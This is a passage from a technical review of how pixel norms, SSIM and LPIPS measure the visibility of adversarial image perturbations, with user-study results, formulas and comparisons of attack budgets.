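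Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) found in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between limiting how many pixels change substantially and keeping the changes smooth. They calculated both properties by formula and did not ask people what they saw. They also tested only values from 1 to 2, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about L3.

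### What pixel distances leave out

Vision scientists have measured many of the things that make a faint pattern visible. Three of them help to explain why no norm fits.

The eye's sensitivity to contrast depends on how coarse or fine a pattern is. Researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, put the peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, with lower sensitivity to both coarser and finer patterns. According to Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, interactions between neighbouring cells in the visual system reduce sensitivity to coarse patterns, which helps people ignore gradual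 changes in lighting. Sensitivity to fine patterns is lower because the eye's optics blur them.

Suppose two striped patterns each change every pixel value in a grey picture by 4/255, alternately up and down. A light and a dark stripe together are 20 pixels wide in the first pattern and two pixels wide in the second. On a typical monitor, where 60 pixels cover one degree of visual angle, the first pattern has 3 cycles per degree and the second has 30. Both patterns are the same distance from the original picture under every Lp norm, but human sensitivity peaks at the first pattern's frequency and is much lower at the second's.

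Cai and colleagues also explain that large patches of a pattern are easier to detect than small ones, up to a limit, and that people need more contrast to see a pattern in dim light. But once a pattern is well above the detection threshold, coarse and fine versions with equal contrast look about equally strong. So a measure that correctly predicts whether people notice a change may still misjudge how strong a visible change looks.

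The second influence is masking, in which the texture already in a picture hides a change. *Learning to Observe* (2019) points out that noise is much easier to notice on a plain background than on a textured one. Masking increases with the contrast of the background, but Lp distance doesn't take that contrast into account because it is calculated only from the differences between the two pictures.

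The third factor is attention. *Learning to Observe* notes that it affects sensitivity particularly when a change occupies a small area. Sen and colleagues use attention to explain the cat result, since people tend to look at an animal's eyes. But the changed values around the eyes were also clustered, while the others were scattered, and a cluster forms a coarser pattern that may be easier to see anywhere in the image. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

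Some measures account for the first two influences directly. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) describes a method that separates coarse from fine detail and multiplies the contrast at each level by the eye's sensitivity to it. The method then divides the difference between the two pictures by a masking signal, which grows with nearby contrast.

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 measures of image and video quality against these properties of human vision. They scored each one by how closely its output followed a pattern's strength relative to the human threshold, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows five of the measures. PSNR is a form of L2 distance on a logarithmic scale, and CIEDE2000 is the colour-difference formula described earlier.

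| Measure | Pattern on a plain background | Pattern hidden by stripes | Pattern hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

No measure in the table does well in all three columns. PSNR and CIEDE2000 respond equally to coarse and fine patterns because they compare one pixel at a time. ColorVideoVDP's first score overstates how well it matches human vision, since its designers built it on the same model of human sensitivity that Hammou and colleagues used as the correct answer.

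### A separate threshold for each picture

The separate thresholds that Sharif and colleagues suggested would account for some of the effect of masking, because a photograph of gravel could have a higher threshold than one of a clear sky. They would not solve the problem within a single picture. An L∞ threshold below 6/255 would exclude the square that people noticed on the panda, but also scattered red changes almost ten times as large that most people missed.

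A separate threshold for each pixel would go further, allowing larger changes in the gravel at the bottom of a photograph than in the sky at the top. But it would still treat the coarse and fine stripes alike, since both change every pixel by the same amount.

Thresholds also depend on the viewer's situation. *Enhancing image quality prediction with self-supervised visual masking* (2023) notes that masking varies with viewing conditions and display size, and that most quality measures ignore this. If a viewer halved their distance from the screen, the fine stripes would go from 30 to 15 cycles per degree, closer to the peak of human sensitivity, but the image file and every Lp distance would stay the same.

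Measuring the thresholds would also take a long time. Sen and colleagues' participants averaged 33 minutes for 34 trials, or about a minute per trial. At that rate, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to measure ten kinds of change in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

### Asking people to choose the closest pictures

One alternative is to let people judge similarity directly. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a search in which a person repeatedly picks, from several altered pictures, the ones that look closest to the original. The search relies only on these choices, so it needs no distance formula or threshold.

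They first checked whether people agree with one another. Twenty participants saw ten original pictures, each with up to 20 altered versions, and chose the five versions closest to each original. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's by 0.73 choices out of five. The five versions with the smallest L1 distance differed from the group's selection by 1.18 choices.

Salamati and colleagues correctly concluded that people largely agree and that L1 distance gives a different ranking, but its ranking differs only slightly from people's. With 20 versions to choose from, a random selection would differ from the group's by 3.75 choices on average, so L1 distance was much closer to human judgement than to chance. All the versions of a picture came from the same search, which may have made them easier to rank by size than the very different changes that Sen and colleagues used.

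Direct judgement is also slow. In one version of the search, a person had to make 180 rounds of choices to produce a single altered picture. An attacker with one important target could do this, but a developer who needs millions of altered pictures for adversarial training could not.

### When L2 distance works well

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) presents its results as evidence against pixel norms, but they are the most favourable evidence for one. The researchers altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, making 360 pictures. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared each picture side by side with its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

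Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with the three usual norms and 15 measures of image quality. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means a measure ranks the pictures in the same order as people do.

| Measure | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

They concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable and that quality measures are a solid alternative. The result for L∞ supports this, but the result for L2 doesn't. Only one of the 15 measures, MAD (most apparent distortion), ranked the pictures better than L2. PSNR had to tie with L2 because, for pictures of the same size, it always falls as L2 distance rises. PSNR did better than L2 on another test, which measured how well a fitted curve predicted the ratings, but the two contain the same information about these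 pictures.

L2 probably did well because the changes varied so much in strength, from invisible to very annoying. Almost any measure of the amount of noise will put such pictures roughly in order. Even L0 reached 0.915, although it ignores how much each pixel changed. Sen and colleagues set a harder test by comparing very different kinds of change at the point where each became visible. L2 distance can therefore be good at predicting whether more noise of a similar kind looks worse but poor at predicting whether people will notice a particular change.

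### Different detection rates at the same budget

An L∞ budget doesn't reliably predict how visible a change will be. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 127 people about pictures altered in four ways, all with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Participants rated how altered each picture looked, from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The share of ratings that were 0 or 1 was 82%, 63%, 27% and 9% for the four kinds of change.

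*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* gives more detail about the differences at 16/255 described in the first section. A budget is only an upper limit, so some of these differences could come from one method using more of it than another. The table therefore also includes the average change to a colour value.

| Method | Average change (in 255ths) | Picked as altered |
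|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.9 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.9 | 30% |

The two methods with smaller average changes were harder to spot, but the size of the changes can't explain the whole result. People picked AnyAttack's pictures much more often than SSA-CWA's, even though AnyAttack's changes were slightly smaller on average.

The largest difference comes from a study of altered patches, each covering 14% of a picture. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, showed 28 people pairs of original and altered pictures and asked which was altered. Participants correctly identified 94.5% of the pictures with one kind of patch and 4.2% of those with another. The two kinds had different budgets, since the patches people noticed had an L∞ limit of 16/255 and the ones they missed had no limit, though their changes weren't necessarily larger. The method behind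 the second kind favoured textured areas and penalised changes to smooth ones, so masking probably accounts for part of the difference.

The L∞ limit on the noticeable patches also kept their L2 distance to at most 9.1. A change to the whole picture within the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 can have an L2 distance of up to 12.2. A defender who set an L2 limit at either value would therefore have accepted patches that people spotted almost every time.

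### How the task changes the answer

These percentages are hard to compare because the experimenters gave people different tasks. In the comparison of four methods, participants had to pick exactly half the pictures, so the four percentages had to average 50%, however visible the changes were. AnyAttack's 84% shows that its pictures looked more altered than the others, but people might have flagged a different share if they could have picked as many pictures as they liked.

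A second experiment in the same study didn't require participants to choose half the pictures. They labelled each of 50 pictures "perturbed" or "clean", 25 of which had been altered by M-Attack-V2. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255, compared with 32% for the same method when they had to choose half. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4%.

Answers to a yes-or-no question also depend on how suspicious people are. In a small study for *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants flagged 43% of the pictures made by a method called DiffAttack, almost the same share as for M-Attack-V2 at 16/255. But they also flagged 8.5% of untouched pictures, compared with 2% in the other study. Vision scientists allow for this with a score called d′ ("d prime"):

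d′ = z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of untouched pictures flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the two kinds of picture apart. The group averages give a d′ of about 1.9 for M-Attack-V2 at 16/255, 1.2 for DiffAttack and 0.9 for M-Attack-V2 at 8/255. People flagged almost the same share of pictures from M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 and DiffAttack, but they could tell M-Attack-V2's from untouched ones more easily. The detection rate alone doesn't show this difference because it leaves out false alarms.

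Suspicion also varies with experience. Panebianco and colleagues found that people who had never heard of adversarial examples rated every kind of picture, including the untouched ones, as more altered than other participants did, but ranked the four kinds of change in the same order. All of Dutta and Zhang's participants had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples.

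Results for DiffAttack also varied a lot between studies. In one, the eight participants accepted 57% of its pictures as original. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, participants mostly rated its pictures as modified, but they used a five-point scale and saw pictures made to fool a robust network.

Side-by-side comparisons avoid some of these problems, but their results depend on which answers people can choose. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 people saw pairs of face photographs, one of them altered, and could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same". With a budget of 4/255, they were wrong 65% of the time. The study treats this as chance, since random answers would be wrong 67% of the time. But people who saw no difference should have answered "the same", which was always wrong. If they all did, the 35%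 of correct answers came from people who had seen the change. The same result could therefore mean that nobody saw anything or that people noticed about a third of the changes.

Dutta and Zhang's participants could also say that both pictures looked clean. Their 4.2% is far below the 25% expected from random choices among four answers, so they evidently chose that option when they saw no difference. If they had been forced to pick one of the two pictures and had guessed whenever they saw no difference, they would have been right about 52% of the time. They might have done better, because people can often choose correctly between pictures they would describe as the same.

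A forced choice between the original and the altered picture is therefore the more demanding test of whether a change is indistinguishable. It may be too demanding a standard when the inspector would never see the original. In that case, the test should show people one picture at a time, include unaltered pictures, and give no hint about how many have changed.

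## What does structural similarity fix, and where does it fail?

Lp distance doesn't account for the texture around a changed pixel. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small neighbourhoods of pixels instead. Its inventors designed it as a general-purpose measure of image quality, and researchers later used it to limit and judge adversarial attacks.

### The three comparisons

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, which stays the same when the lighting changes. SSIM takes a patch x from the original picture and the patch y at the same position in the altered one. For each patch it calculates the average brightness μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures contrast. It also calculates the covariance σxy, which is high when the same pixels are lighter than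 average in both patches. It then compares brightness, contrast and structure:

l = (2·μx·μy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2·σx·σy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

s = (σxy + C₃) / (σx·σy + C₃)

Each term equals 1 when the two patches match in that respect. The first depends mainly on the relative change in brightness, in line with Weber's law, under which the smallest visible change is roughly proportional to the existing brightness. The second depends on the relative change in contrast. The third is close to an ordinary correlation and turns negative when light and dark swap places.

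For pixel values from 0 to 255, the constants are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2. They keep the ratios stable in very dark or very plain patches. Wang and colleagues called the values somewhat arbitrary but found that changing them made little difference. Multiplying the three terms gives

SSIM = (2·μx·μy + C₁)(2·σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The patch is 11 by 11 pixels, weighted towards its centre by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The software moves the patch across the picture one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average of the scores at all positions.

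SSIM scores from different programs aren't always comparable. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared widely used versions in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* and found that they differ in window shape, how they treat borders and whether they shrink large pictures first. An SSIM limit therefore means little without the name of the program used to compute the score.

### Two changes with the same squared error

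Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel differences. Two changes to the same picture with equal MSE also have equal L2 distance. Suppose one change brightens every pixel in a patch by 20 levels, and another adds independent random noise with a variance of 400. Both have an MSE of 400.

If the patch has a mean of 100, brightening raises it to 120. Contrast and structure stay the same, so the score is (2 × 100 × 120 + 6.5) / (100² + 120² + 6.5), or about 0.98. If the patch has a variance of 400, the noise doubles that to 800 and leaves the covariance at 400. The score is then (800 + 58.5) / (1,200 + 58.5), or about 0.68. The next table shows the effect of the same noise on a strongly textured patch and a completely plain one.

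| Change, all with an MSE of 400 | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening, patch mean of 100 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Noise, patch variance of 2,500 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Noise, patch variance of 400 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Noise, plain patch | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |

SSIM therefore allows for masking, which no Lp norm does. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 after uniform brightening and 0.92 after a contrast stretch, but 0.77 after adding scattered black and white specks, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression.

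A change can have a high SSIM score and still be visible. Wang and colleagues said that people could easily see the difference in the contrast-stretched boats picture, but they considered its quality good because almost all of its detail was recoverable. They tested SSIM against people's quality ratings of 344 compressed photographs, and it predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other measures did. Those ratings measured quality rather than detectability, which may partly explain why SSIM did not stay constant in Sen and colleagues' experiment on just-noticeable differences.

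SSIM is also closer to L2 distance than its formula suggests. If the two patches have the same average brightness, then

1 − SSIM = (σx² + σy² − 2·σxy) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

The numerator is the mean squared error, and the denominator is roughly the total contrast of the two patches. SSIM therefore gives squared error less weight in high-contrast patches, but it still compares pixels at matching positions.

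### Dark patches and colours

SSIM's brightness term is a poor guide to visible differences near black. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) compared plain grey pictures and found low scores for black against a grey of level 2 out of 255, although people can hardly tell them apart. The formula gives that pair 0.62, but it gives 0.99 to two light greys of levels 200 and 230, which are easy to tell apart. *Understanding SSIM* points out that Weber's law concerns a spot against its background within one picture, while SSIM applies it to a comparison between two pictures.

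How structural similarity handles colour depends on the software. Many programs convert both pictures to greyscale first, so they miss any colour change that doesn't alter the grey value. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. Programs that score red, green and blue separately may instead penalise colour changes too heavily, which Vu and colleagues blamed for the low scores of their own colour changes.

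### Aligning the pictures first

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, brought SSIM into adversarial research early on. They argued that an adversarial example may differ noticeably from the original as long as it is a plausible view of the same thing, such as a face from a slightly different angle. Their perceptual adversarial similarity score, PASS, has two steps. It first looks for the shift, rotation, resizing or change of perspective that best lines up the altered picture with the original, and then it calculates SSIM on the aligned pair. An altered picture x′ counts as adversarial if

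f(x′) ≠ y and PASS(x′, x) ≥ τ

where y is the correct label and τ is a threshold.

One variant of the fast gradient sign method follows the raw gradient, which concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. On MNIST, this variant had larger L∞ distances than the original method but better PASS scores.

Rozsa and colleagues found that a good PASS threshold varies from one dataset to another. Their sample MNIST digits scored between about 0.96 and 0.98, while for ImageNet training they kept only pictures above 0.99. They also found that networks trained on digits with middling PASS scores made fewer errors than networks trained only on the least altered digits, which had the highest scores.

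Rozsa and colleagues called the score psychometric but did not test it on observers. Alignment can also undo changes that matter. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, but alignment could rotate it back to match the original. It could also undo the stretching of a face, which they gave as an example of a change a human operator would notice.

### SSIM as the attacker's limit

In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) replaced the limit on Lp distance with a limit on SSIM. Their attack looks for an image that the model misclassifies while keeping SSIM's brightness term and its combined contrast and structure term each above a minimum. They split the formula because each term is easier to optimise than the product. Whenever an image falls below either minimum, the search raises the penalty.

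They ran the attack in two ways, starting either from the original picture or from the result of the elastic net attack, which keeps a mixture of L1 and L2 distance small. One MNIST digit shows why they wanted a different measure. The elastic net attack and the SSIM attack that started from its result changed a 3 by almost the same amount:

| Attack on the digit 3 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
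| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM, starting from elastic net | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The first picture is nearly unreadable, while the second is still plainly a 3.

A standard attack limited to L∞ changes of up to 0.3 succeeded on 7% of the digits against an MNIST network trained to resist changes of that size. The elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all of them. More than 80% of attempts still succeeded when Hameed and György required an SSIM of at least 0.8.

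They then attacked three robust CIFAR-10 networks, including the one trained by Mądry and colleagues, using 1,000 test pictures. Both SSIM attacks always succeeded against all three when the altered pictures didn't have to meet a minimum SSIM score. The network that had best withstood the standard attack used a defence called feature scattering. The SSIM attack did about 10 percentage points better than elastic net against this network when the altered picture had to score at least 0.8, and 20 points better when it had to score at least 0.9.

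Hameed and György concluded that SSIM attacks can break the best defences while keeping the pictures recognisable, but the attacks weren't confined to the budgets that the networks had trained for. The altered 3, for example, contains a change of 0.99, more than three times the MNIST limit. Like the results for rotations and hue shifts, these show that training within an L∞ budget gives little protection against harmful changes outside it, but they don't show that the networks failed within it.

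### Throwing out ruined pictures

SSIM also helped to check other attacks. When Hameed and György raised the L∞ budget from 8/255 to 20/255, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 45.9% to 14.5%. But many of the altered pictures no longer showed the original object. Some pictures of aeroplanes and deer used against another network looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. Counting such pictures as mistakes exaggerates a network's weakness.

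Sorting the pictures by SSIM made it quick to find the worst ones. Hameed and György judged by eye that CIFAR-10 pictures scoring about 0.7 or more were usually recognisable. Against the feature-scattering network, 4.5% of the elastic net attack's successes scored below that threshold, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack.

They also improved the standard attack without changing how it searches. The attack takes 20 steps and normally returns the last picture, even if an earlier one had already fooled the network. Their filtered version returns the successful picture with the highest SSIM. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, filtering raised the success rate by roughly 6% to 11%.

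A cut-off of 0.7 is meant to preserve the label, but it does not make changes invisible. Hameed and György could still see alterations in pictures that scored 0.95 or more. They based the cut-off on their own inspection of the pictures, and it may not suit other datasets, since the legible MNIST 3 scored only 0.58.

Researchers still use SSIM both to limit attacks and to report how much they change an image. *DASH* (2025) uses it as the limit and reports similar results with LPIPS. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin* (2026) limits attacks by L∞ distance and also reports SSIM, with a median of 0.978 for successful attacks at a budget of 2/255. It notes that its side-by-side pictures do not establish that people would miss the changes.

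### Why a rotated horse scores 0.36

Sharif and colleagues calculated an SSIM of only 0.36 for the horse that a network labelled a truck after a small rotation and shift. A lower limit of 0.7 would exclude this picture, although anyone can see that it shows the same horse.

This failure occurs because SSIM's windows stay in place when the content moves. Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for patches that are already aligned. After a shift, each window compares one part of the horse with a neighbouring part, and the covariance falls. The black and white stripes from the section on rotations are again the extreme case. Shifting them by one pixel gives an SSIM of −0.996, almost the lowest possible score. Plain grey scores 0.004 against the same stripes, so SSIM, like L2 distance, rates a blank picture as closer to the original than a shifted copy is.

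Complex-wavelet SSIM repairs this for small movements. Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, first describe each neighbourhood by wavelets, which are short ripples of a given size and direction. Each wavelet gives a complex number c with a magnitude, for how strongly the ripple is present, and a phase, for where its peaks fall. The score for a neighbourhood is

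(2·|Σ cx·cy*| + K) / (Σ|cx|² + Σ|cy|² + K)

where K is a small constant and the star reverses the sign of the phase. When the content moves slightly, all the phases in a neighbourhood change by about the same angle and the magnitudes hardly change. That common angle factors out of the sum, and the absolute value removes it, so the score stays near 1. Blurring changes the magnitudes, and other distortions disturb the phases unevenly, so the score falls.

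The table shows the scores for several versions of one photograph.

| Change | MSE | SSIM | Complex-wavelet SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Anticlockwise rotation | 590 | 0.549 | 0.917 |
| Zooming out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Blurring | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |

Ordinary SSIM scores the shifted photograph below the blurred one, while the wavelet version scores it above. In a second test, Wang and Simoncelli matched 2,430 shifted, resized, rotated and blurred digits to ten templates. The wavelet version matched 97.7% of them correctly, and ordinary SSIM and MSE each matched less than 60%.

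The repair works only when the movement is small compared with the wavelets, so it would not handle rotations as large as the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed. Another variant, multi-scale SSIM, combines scores from five versions of the picture, each half the width of the last. A one-pixel shift becomes half a pixel in the second version and a quarter in the third, so the coarser scores should drop less, but the full-size version still counts towards the combined score.

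### Why a swapped face scores 0.95

SSIM can also be high for pictures that people would never confuse. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 between photographs of two different animals. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the result scored 0.95 against the original. Adding random noise to the originals left the subjects recognisable but gave lower scores, 0.77 for the animal and 0.87 for the actor. Any threshold low enough to include these noisy copies would also include the other animal and the other face. The two examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

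Structural similarity averages its scores over windows, so a large change in one area can leave the overall score high. Suppose a new face affects 8% of the windows and their average score drops to 0.4, while the rest of the picture is untouched. The overall score is 1 − 0.08 × 0.6, or about 0.95. Noise affects every window and lowers the score most in plain areas. Moving each pixel randomly up or down by 8 levels gives a score of 0.48 in a plain patch, even though 8/255 is the usual L∞ budget.

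An attacker could exploit this. If the minimum SSIM is 0.95, they could reduce about 5% of the windows to a score of zero and leave everything else alone. That is enough to replace a square roughly 40 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about L2 distance and small objects therefore also applies to SSIM.

Complex-wavelet SSIM doesn't fix this, because it also averages over the picture. A more promising repair is to weight the windows. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, used a version of SSIM in which each window has the weight

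log[ (1 + σx²/C₂)(1 + σy²/C₂) ]

A window that is plain in both pictures gets a weight of zero, so a face would count for more than the blank wall behind it. But a leafy background would also get a high weight, and the formula doesn't account for the face mattering more than the leaves.

### Searching for pictures on which two measures disagree

Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation competition (unrelated to the quality measure called MAD in the previous section) compares two measures by searching for the pictures on which they disagree most. The usual method is to collect distorted pictures and check which measure agrees best with people's ratings. But even thousands of pictures are a tiny sample of all possible ones, and the measures may agree on most of them.

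To compare MSE with SSIM, the search starts from a photograph with random noise added. It then changes the picture to make SSIM as high as possible while MSE stays fixed. At each step it takes the gradient of SSIM, the direction in which SSIM rises fastest, and removes the part that would alter MSE:

G = G_SSIM − [ (G_SSIM · G_MSE) / (G_MSE · G_MSE) ] × G_MSE

The search moves the picture a little way along G, then corrects any small drift in MSE. Moving in the opposite direction gives the picture with the lowest SSIM. People then see the two results beside the original and choose the better one. If they choose easily and agree with one another, MSE wrongly scores the two pictures as equal. The search then swaps the two measures, holding SSIM fixed while raising or lowering MSE.

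The 2004 paper on SSIM used an early version of this search, which changes a picture's SSIM score while keeping its MSE fixed. Starting from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30, the search found one picture with a score of 0.93 and another with a score of −0.54, all at an MSE of 2,500. Sharif and colleagues used the same algorithm to make the photographs for their user study.

For the full comparison, Wang and Simoncelli used ten photographs at ten noise levels, which gave 200 pairs. Five people, one of them an author, judged every pair twice with no time limit. At the lowest noise levels, they chose at random because all the pictures looked like the original. At medium and high levels, they could tell the two pictures in a pair apart much more easily when the pictures had equal MSE than when they had equal SSIM.

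Although SSIM won the comparison, it gave equal scores to two pictures of visibly different quality. Both had obvious faults, but one looked worse because its damage was concentrated in a few small areas. This is the same weakness seen with the swapped face, but here the search found it automatically. At high noise levels, people disagreed about which picture in such pairs was better, so the experiment is less conclusive about how badly SSIM fails than about how badly MSE does.

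A failure found this way is clear evidence against a measure, but finding none proves little, since the search can stop before it reaches the worst case. The search may also produce pictures unlike anything a camera would. This matters less for adversarial research, because an attacker working under an SSIM limit can also search for unusual pictures. SSIM's good record on compressed photographs is weak evidence that it will do well against someone looking for its mistakes.

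Ma et al. later extended the technique in *Group MAD Competition*, comparing 16 quality measures by selecting the most revealing pairs from 94,880 distorted pictures instead of generating new ones. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied the same idea to image classifiers, searching a large unlabelled collection for pictures on which the classifiers' predictions strongly disagree.

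## How does a threat model built on a learned perceptual metric work?

SSIM compares neighbourhoods of pixels with three fixed formulas. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead measures how different two pictures look by comparing their effects on a neural network trained to classify images, which contains more than a thousand detectors for edges, textures and parts of objects. Researchers have since used LPIPS in place of Lp distance to limit how much an attacker can change an image, and have trained classifiers to resist attacks within that limit.

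### From activations to a distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on existing image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG. Each layer of such a network divides the picture into a grid of positions. At each position it produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each detector. To compare two pictures, the software takes four steps:

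- It runs both pictures through the same network and records the activations of several layers, five in the case of AlexNet or VGG.
- It divides the list at each position by its Euclidean length, so that every list has a length of 1.
- It subtracts one picture's list from the other's, and may multiply each difference by a weight for that detector.
- It squares the results and adds them up at each position, averages over all the positions in a layer, and then adds the layers together.

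In symbols,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ [ 1/(Hₗ·Wₗ) · Σ ‖ vₗ ⊙ (aₗ − a′ₗ) ‖² ]

where the inner sum runs over the positions in layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the grid, aₗ and a′ₗ are the two normalised lists at a position, and vₗ holds the weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists detector by detector.

Suppose a layer has only two detectors, which respond to one position in the original picture with values of 3 and 4. This vector has a length of 5, so normalising it gives 0.6 and 0.8. If a change to the picture doubles both responses, the normalised vector stays the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If the responses become 4 and 3, the position adds 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative strength of the features at each position, not on their overall strength.

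A position in a deep layer covers a sizeable patch of the picture, so LPIPS depends less on single pixels than L2 distance does. But it still compares the two images position by position, which may be why it did no better than a pixel-by-pixel distance in Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' test of rotations.

### The human choices behind it

To check LPIPS and fit its weights, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements online. For each judgement, a participant saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. This took about three seconds. The patches were small so that people would focus on fine detail instead of what the picture showed.

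Some distortions were standard, such as noise, blur, small shifts and JPEG compression, applied alone or in pairs. Others came from neural networks built to produce typical flaws, or from real software for tasks such as sharpening video and colouring black-and-white photographs.

The table shows how often each measure agreed with people's choices, averaged over six test sets. The three networks had no fitted weights. FSIM is the same type of measure as SSIM.

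| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet activations | 68.9% |
| SqueezeNet activations | 68.6% |
| VGG activations | 67.0% |
| FSIM | 63.8% |
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. People often disagree with one another, so 73.9% is a realistic target, and AlexNet scores about halfway between L2 and that target.

The networks had learned to name objects without training on any similarity judgements. Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, did about as well, but networks with random weights did little better than the older measures. Zhang and colleagues concluded that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world.

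Fitting the weights meant learning one number for each detector (1,472 for VGG) and leaving the network unchanged. This raised agreement with human judgements on the outputs of real software by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. Retraining a whole network on the judgements improved its scores on the artificial distortions but lowered them on the outputs of real software.

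In a separate test, people saw two patches one after the other and said whether they were the same. Measures that predicted people's choices well in the main experiment also tended to do well here, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores. This is relevant to adversarial examples, where the usual question is whether people can see a change at all. But none of the distortions were designed to exploit errors in LPIPS.

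### An LPIPS budget

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) started from an ideal rule that lets an attacker make any change people can't detect. This is the stricter of the two standards described earlier. The rule allows every picture x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, where x is the original picture, d* is the true perceptual distance and ε* is the threshold of visibility.

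Nobody can compute d*, so they replaced it with LPIPS and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. A picture x′ is an adversarial example of x under this model when

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

Here f(x′) is the model's label for x′, y is the correct label, and φ(x) is one list of all the normalised activations, scaled so that each layer counts equally regardless of its grid size.

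This version leaves out the fitted weights, so it doesn't need human judgements. It also takes the square root of Zhang and colleagues' sum, so a budget of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in their formula. If we picture each list of activations as an arrow, the budget limits how far the arrows can turn. When a change affects all positions and all five AlexNet layers equally, a budget of 0.5 lets each arrow turn by about 13 degrees, and a budget of 1 by about 26.

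Laidlaw and colleagues note that the true threshold may differ from picture to picture, but their budget, like the usual Lp budget, is the same for every picture.

### Why it is hard to stay within the budget

Projected gradient descent finds the best step and then moves the picture back inside the budget. Both operations are easy with Lp distance. Under an L∞ budget, for example, the sign of the gradient gives the best step, and projection cuts any change larger than ε down to ε.

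LPIPS makes both operations difficult because a neural network computes the distance, so no simple formula gives the nearest allowed picture. The allowed set can also be non-convex, so a picture halfway between two allowed pictures may be outside the budget.

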